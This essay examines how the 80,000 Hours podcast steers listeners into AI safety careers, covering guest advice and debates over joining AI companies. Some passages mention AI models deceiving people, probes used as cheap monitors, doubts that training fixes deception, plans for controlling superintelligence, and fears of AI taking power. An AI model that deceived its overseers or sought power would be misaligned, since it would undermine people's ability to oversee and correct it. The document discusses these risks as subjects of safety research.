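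There may be more of these stories than the written record suggests. If guests have said on air that they used to be listeners, those remarks are spread across the transcripts of more than 160 interviews from 2020 to 2024 alone. People who write about their careers also tend to remember specific events, and someone who has listened to a podcast on the way to work for four years has no such event to report. Nanda, by contrast, can say which year he had his call, and Kaufman remembers that he spoke with Redwood's chief executive in a hot tub.

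A good first-person account could show how listening leads to a job, for example through a vacancy mentioned in an interview or an application for advising. Like the surveys, it couldn't show how common that route is or what would have happened without the podcast. Brewer guesses that the people in Oxford brought forward an interest in AI safety by perhaps six months. Julian Hazell, who also works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that a grant and a GovAI fellowship made him useful much sooner. Both are careful guesses, and a listener's answer about the podcast would be no more certain.

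### From interest to a decision

Bergal suspects that groups and workshops come up so often because programmes and events, especially in-person ones with people at a similar career stage, often lead people to take a career change seriously for the first time. Until then, they may have followed the subject online in an abstract, detached way. She presents this as speculation based on anecdotes.

Several accounts suggest that in-person contact mattered. Kaufman thinks he probably wouldn't have considered AI safety seriously without being around clever people who planned to work on it. Floyd left Icecone convinced that he should do something about AI with his life, partly because the organisers had spent so much on each participant that he took it as a sign they wanted him in particular. By 2018, 80,000 Hours had also found that its most valuable career changes almost always involved some in-person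 contact.

However, getting a response to your own situation may matter more than meeting in person. Nanda and Perez both changed direction after calls, and Bloom decided to act after reading a post, before he had spoken to most of the people who later advised him. Bergal herself lists content, including 80,000 Hours', among the things that have worked, but she says a few books, blogs and videos get most of the results, whereas an event can be useful without being exceptional.

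If she is right about events, the podcast might mainly influence people earlier, by getting them interested. The accounts support this only weakly. People name fiction, books, websites and friends as their early influences, and Nanda, Hobbhahn and Hernandez all became interested before the podcast existed. The accounts of the two listeners from 2018 suggest that it influences people somewhat later, when they already know the arguments but have doubts or haven't decided what to do. That would also fit 80,000 Hours' description of the podcast as a way to keep people engaged.

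The show's recent focus on AI could make it worse at reaching people who are new to the subject. 80,000 Hours expected in November 2025 that about 80% of episodes would be about AI for the foreseeable future. In the discussion that followed, one commenter could not imagine the podcast getting anyone interested in AI work, because people who didn't already care about AI would never listen. Another had recommended it to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since the change of focus. A member of the podcast team replied that they had also begun to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive. But the critics were EA Forum readers who knew the older episodes well, so their reactions are a poor guide to how someone new to AI would respond to an interview that YouTube recommends.

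## Which jobs the podcast points listeners towards

For most of its history the podcast covered many causes, and some of its career advice applied to almost any job. In *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky suggested that a skill could be worth having even if it never led to a job connected with effective altruism, because someone who became very good at it would get to know other capable people and could then influence them. Recent guests have been more specific about which problem listeners should work on, and often where.

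### The 2025 focus on AGI

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years it also put time into other causes. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Staff thought frontier AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms settled. Old articles and episodes would stay available, but new material on other subjects would have to meet a much higher standard. Staff now judge a piece of work by how much it would help AI go better, so an interview about engineered pandemics could qualify if AI makes them more likely.

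Shifting towards AI was a bigger change for the podcast than for the advising team, which already gave priority to people interested in AI. In the November 2025 update that put AI's share of future episodes at about 80%, Hutchinson wrote that she wanted the show to guide people's decisions in their current roles as well as their decisions about where to work. More influential people were having to make decisions about AI without any background in it. The team was also focusing less on university students, who take longer to reach jobs where they can use what they hear.

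This second aim makes the podcast's influence harder to measure. A civil servant who drafts a better regulation after hearing an interview has not changed careers, so 80,000 Hours would have no plan change to count.

### Inside an AI company

The fullest advice on working at a frontier company comes from Neel Nanda, whose interview ran in two parts. In the first, he told 80,000 Hours that interpretability researchers will probably never understand a model well enough to guarantee that it isn't deceiving anyone, but that he still expects their tools to be useful. One example is the probe, a simple statistical test that checks a model's internal activity for a particular idea, such as "this request is harmful". Probes take so little computation that a company could run one every time somebody uses the model.

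In the second part, which 80,000 Hours released in September 2025, Nanda explained how a technique like this gets into a product. The people who decide want to know whether it works, what it costs to run, how hard it is to add to code that many teams share, and what side effects it has. Academic papers often don't check, for example, whether a monitor flags harmless requests. Safety staff inside the company can find these things out and write the code themselves, so the second part gives listeners a fairly exact description of a job that follows from the first part's discussion of risk.

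Nanda doesn't think caring about safety is a good enough reason to join a company. He called it "probably better than nothing", but said people could do much better with a plan. At Google DeepMind, a few senior people such as his manager, Rohin Shah, make the case for safety to the rest of the organisation, and most of the others help by giving them good research and working code. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, was more pessimistic. She had told Wiblin that machine-learning researchers often join these companies hoping to influence big decisions, but spend their time on research and may lack the political skills. When Wiblin put this to Nanda, he thought there was some truth in it.

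He was even more cautious about companies with a weak safety culture. He wants all of them to have excellent safety teams, but would send only people who are good at getting things done in organisations, can work calmly with colleagues they disagree with, and think independently. He finds it hard to hold a very different view from the people around him, and said that people probably shouldn't go unless they are better at it than he is.

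Nanda also told listeners about specific openings. He invited good software engineers, especially those already at Google, to email him about a small team that speeds up DeepMind's safety research. He sent people looking for mentorship to MATS, which was taking applications at the time. For people who would rather work outside the companies, he praised METR and Redwood Research, because their staff talk to company researchers throughout a project instead of presenting the results at the end. He advised applicants to build a record of published research, which counts wherever they did it. He also told PhD students to leave if a serious organisation offered them a better research job, though he admitted he was biased, having recently hired someone out of a PhD.

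He also said that AI needs civil servants, politicians, journalists, economists and forecasters. But he named no employers for them, and nearly all his practical advice was for people who want to do technical research.

In the same interview, Wiblin said that the show had become less focused on career advice, partly because advice that helps one person can harm another. But the team still releases some, including *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work*, an April 2025 compilation of advice from 16 former guests. The podcast's index has 241 entries under "Career advice & strategy", though staff presumably apply that label very broadly.

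### Policy, operations and the three-month plan

Benjamin Todd offered more to people without a technical background. In his May 2026 interview, given to promote his new book of career advice, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours began with the chance that AI will soon automate AI research. He described three scenarios, in which this happens within a couple of years, happens in the early 2030s, or comes only after a plateau that could last decades. He said listeners should not all plan for the first. Someone with ten years in government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so a student may do better to build skills and plan for a slightly later date. People who are already senior have less to gain from waiting.

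Todd then described how people move into the field within months. They work through an introductory reading list and take a course, often one of BlueDot Impact's. They decide whether they are better suited to operations, communications and policy, technical research or a specialism such as law. Then they talk to as many people as possible at organisations they might join, and ask what to do in the next three months to become strong candidates. They apply widely, including to fellowships, and use any spare time to produce work they can show employers.

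He said organisations 80,000 Hours had surveyed often reported a shortage of people in operations, which includes management, recruitment and accounting. Communications and government were short of people too. His example of someone with a policy career was Jess Whittlestone, who had wanted to be a philosopher. She went into evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, then moved to AI policy, which she eventually led at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

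Todd warned that many of these jobs are very competitive. People who get no offers could spend a year or two learning a useful skill while working in a start-up, in government or on another cause. They could also stay where they are and donate, correct misconceptions about AI, or build political support for a pause in its development. He mentioned METR as somewhere donations could help, since it had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter.

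Qureshi, who hosted the interview, opened the episode with an advertisement for about nine vacancies at 80,000 Hours itself. She ended her written summary by sending readers to the organisation's advising service and its guide to entering the field in three months. Matt Beard, the adviser who wrote the guide, told readers that almost everyone he had advised who found work in AI safety had followed its steps. He doesn't say how many people followed them and didn't find work in the field, so his claim doesn't show how often the steps lead to a job.

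### Founding a nonprofit

Max Nadeau, who makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, wants some listeners to start their own organisations. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed why nonprofits can do more for safety than frontier companies. Coefficient Giving has a list of dozens of organisations it would like someone to found. Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million before they have results, and $2 million to $20 million once they have some. Coefficient Giving recently gave $160 million to Resolution, a new research centre.

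The gaps Nadeau most wants filled suggest why he favours nonprofits. One is independent assessment of AI companies' safety claims, which the companies can't credibly provide themselves. He also wants shared infrastructure to speed up the whole field and research on aligning systems far more powerful than today's. His main warning is that good research is not enough unless somebody uses it or changes a decision because of it, and that few founders can explain convincingly how that would happen.

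Resolution's founder, Geoffrey Irving, was also a guest in 2026. He had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and had been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. In his view, the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will. Nadeau and Irving gave listeners an alternative to the jobs Nanda described.

Nadeau's employer is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so he is hardly a neutral guest. The host disclosed this funding when introducing an earlier interview with Karnofsky, and also told listeners that Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of the AI lab Anthropic.

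### Where listeners went

The transcripts and episode descriptions show what guests recommended, but there is very little evidence of where listeners then went to work. Todd said that people who answered 80,000 Hours' call to work on AI in 2015 or 2016 are now often senior figures in nonprofits, research teams and governments. The podcast did not exist then, so this is at most evidence about the organisation's other work. The people Beard described as successes had all spoken to an adviser. Wiblin said that Nanda had mentored about 50 people, of whom seven were at frontier AI companies and several were in government or regulatory roles. Many of the 50 came through MATS, and nobody has reported how many were listeners.

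Therefore, no one can say whether the podcast has sent more people to Anthropic, think tanks or nonprofits. This uncertainty matters for the first of two common objections to the podcast's advice.

### Does it help the companies build AGI?

Some critics think that safety-minded people who join frontier companies speed up the technology they fear. When one critic, Remmelt, raised this on the EA Forum, Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that staff did not think technical safety research at these companies was harmful on balance. But when 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI, it gave working at an AI company as an example of a role in which someone could do a lot of accidental harm.

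Nanda went further than Hilton. He argued on the podcast that safety work which doesn't make models more useful is probably bad safety work, because the aim is to get models to do what people want, and customers will pay for that. He judges a project by whether it helps safety more than it helps capabilities in general. Wiblin asked whether companies would then do such work anyway. Nanda thought they would do a hurried version once a problem became urgent. The usual fix is to train the model on more examples of good behaviour, which he doesn't expect to work against deception. His case for joining a company depends heavily on his claim that better solutions would otherwise come too late.

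For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours staff asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that also advance AI capabilities. Eleven replied, and they disagreed widely.

One expert wrote that while nobody knows how to aim AGI, capabilities work mainly hastens the destruction of everything, and that this far outweighs any influence gained inside the field. This expert would still accept some work that a careful team kept private. Another thought the arguments for and against were about equally strong, and would let a junior person take such a job to learn if they kept friends who worry about AI and kept reading about the risks. Otherwise they might adopt their colleagues' views without hearing a good argument for them. A third recommended the companies to people early in their careers, since what they learn probably does more good than their junior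 work does harm, but advised against most senior jobs in fundraising or publicity. At the other end of the range, an expert thought the line between safety and capabilities was often too blurred to be useful, and that commercial incentives to improve AI were far stronger than anything 80,000 Hours' readers could add.

Much of this depends on how much one recruit can speed up a company, and how much the company will change the recruit. A narrator read all 11 answers aloud for 80,000 Hours, but the recording went out on the podcast's sister feed, 80k After Hours, so people who follow only the main show may have missed it.

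Commenters had the same dispute under Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, though about capacity-building in general rather than the podcast. One worried that such programmes lead people into capabilities work. Another replied with a hypothetical example in which 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme adds 500 to each group, improving the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. Commenters put the real split among MATS alumni at between 8 and about 33 people in safety for each one in capabilities, far better than the even split in the example.

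This answer assumes that the ratio is what matters. In the example, the capabilities workforce also grows by 5%. If the main danger is that AGI arrives too soon, a better ratio may not make up for that growth. Nobody can apply the MATS figures to the podcast, because it has no such count of its listeners.

A third commenter made a more serious accusation. They said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people working on catastrophic risks, and that if those companies count, capacity-building has probably done more harm than good so far. Bergal replied that anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies should also credit it for the wider movement concerned about these risks. Without that movement, she thinks, the world would have faced the same dangers with less awareness of them, and any extra time wouldn't have made up for that. She also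 expects any acceleration from now on to be much smaller, because so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons. Her second point is stronger because it doesn't depend on guessing how the last 15 years would have gone without OpenAI.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar point about credit but thought some capacity-building predictably does great harm. His rough test is whether a programme mostly moves people into places that reward them for building more powerful AI, or into positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. The podcast does some of both. Nanda recruited for Google DeepMind, while Nadeau was looking for founders who would check the companies' claims.

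In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) makes the broader complaint that the whole movement has grown too close to AI companies. People do move between the two. For example, Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving the movement's main funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

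### Does an AI show reach anyone new?

The second objection comes from listeners. Matt, the commenter who could not imagine the new podcast getting anyone interested in AI work, thought the old one could have. He said many of his friends would happily have listened to three hours on vaccines, subscribed, and learned about AI later, but most are now sick of hearing about AI and he has nothing to send them. Another commenter disliked the change despite working in AI and being interested in safety.

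Wiblin replied to Matt that he shared the worry about narrowness and repetition, but that the team now had a different idea of how it could do good, and that EA Forum readers would probably never enjoy the show as much as they once had. Matt answered that the show had become less interesting to everyone. Wiblin then argued that a show can be influential without being very interesting, and gave the AI Policy Podcast as an example. He said episodes might be useful to people already persuaded by something else, or improve understanding among people who work on AI. He also pointed to the newcomers who find the show through YouTube's algorithm. Even so, he concluded that the show had "swung too far away" from what people liked, and that he needed more unexpected guests and a wider range of topics.

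The point about YouTube only partly answers the objection. Newcomers can now hear about AI without first subscribing for some other reason, but YouTube presumably recommends interviews about AI mostly to people who already watch videos about it, and Matt's friends don't.

80,000 Hours had faced a similar objection when it announced the focus on AGI. One commenter wanted it to keep its broad career advice and launch the AI work under another name, arguing that new projects could not quickly replace an organisation that people had trusted for 13 years. Staff replied that they had considered a separate website and might still build one. They accepted that they could lose some of their traditional audience, and that this might even reduce their impact on AI, but they thought a narrower focus could reach new people.

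The podcast's range of subjects did not widen much in 2026. 80,000 Hours lists eight interviews numbered 248 to 255. Seven were about AI, and the eighth was about staying sane while working on catastrophic risks. The opinions were more varied. Irving expected superintelligence within two or three years, while Toby Ord thought transformative AI was probably a decade away. The team also held its first debate, between one researcher who is most afraid of AI taking power and another who is just as worried about people using AI to take it.
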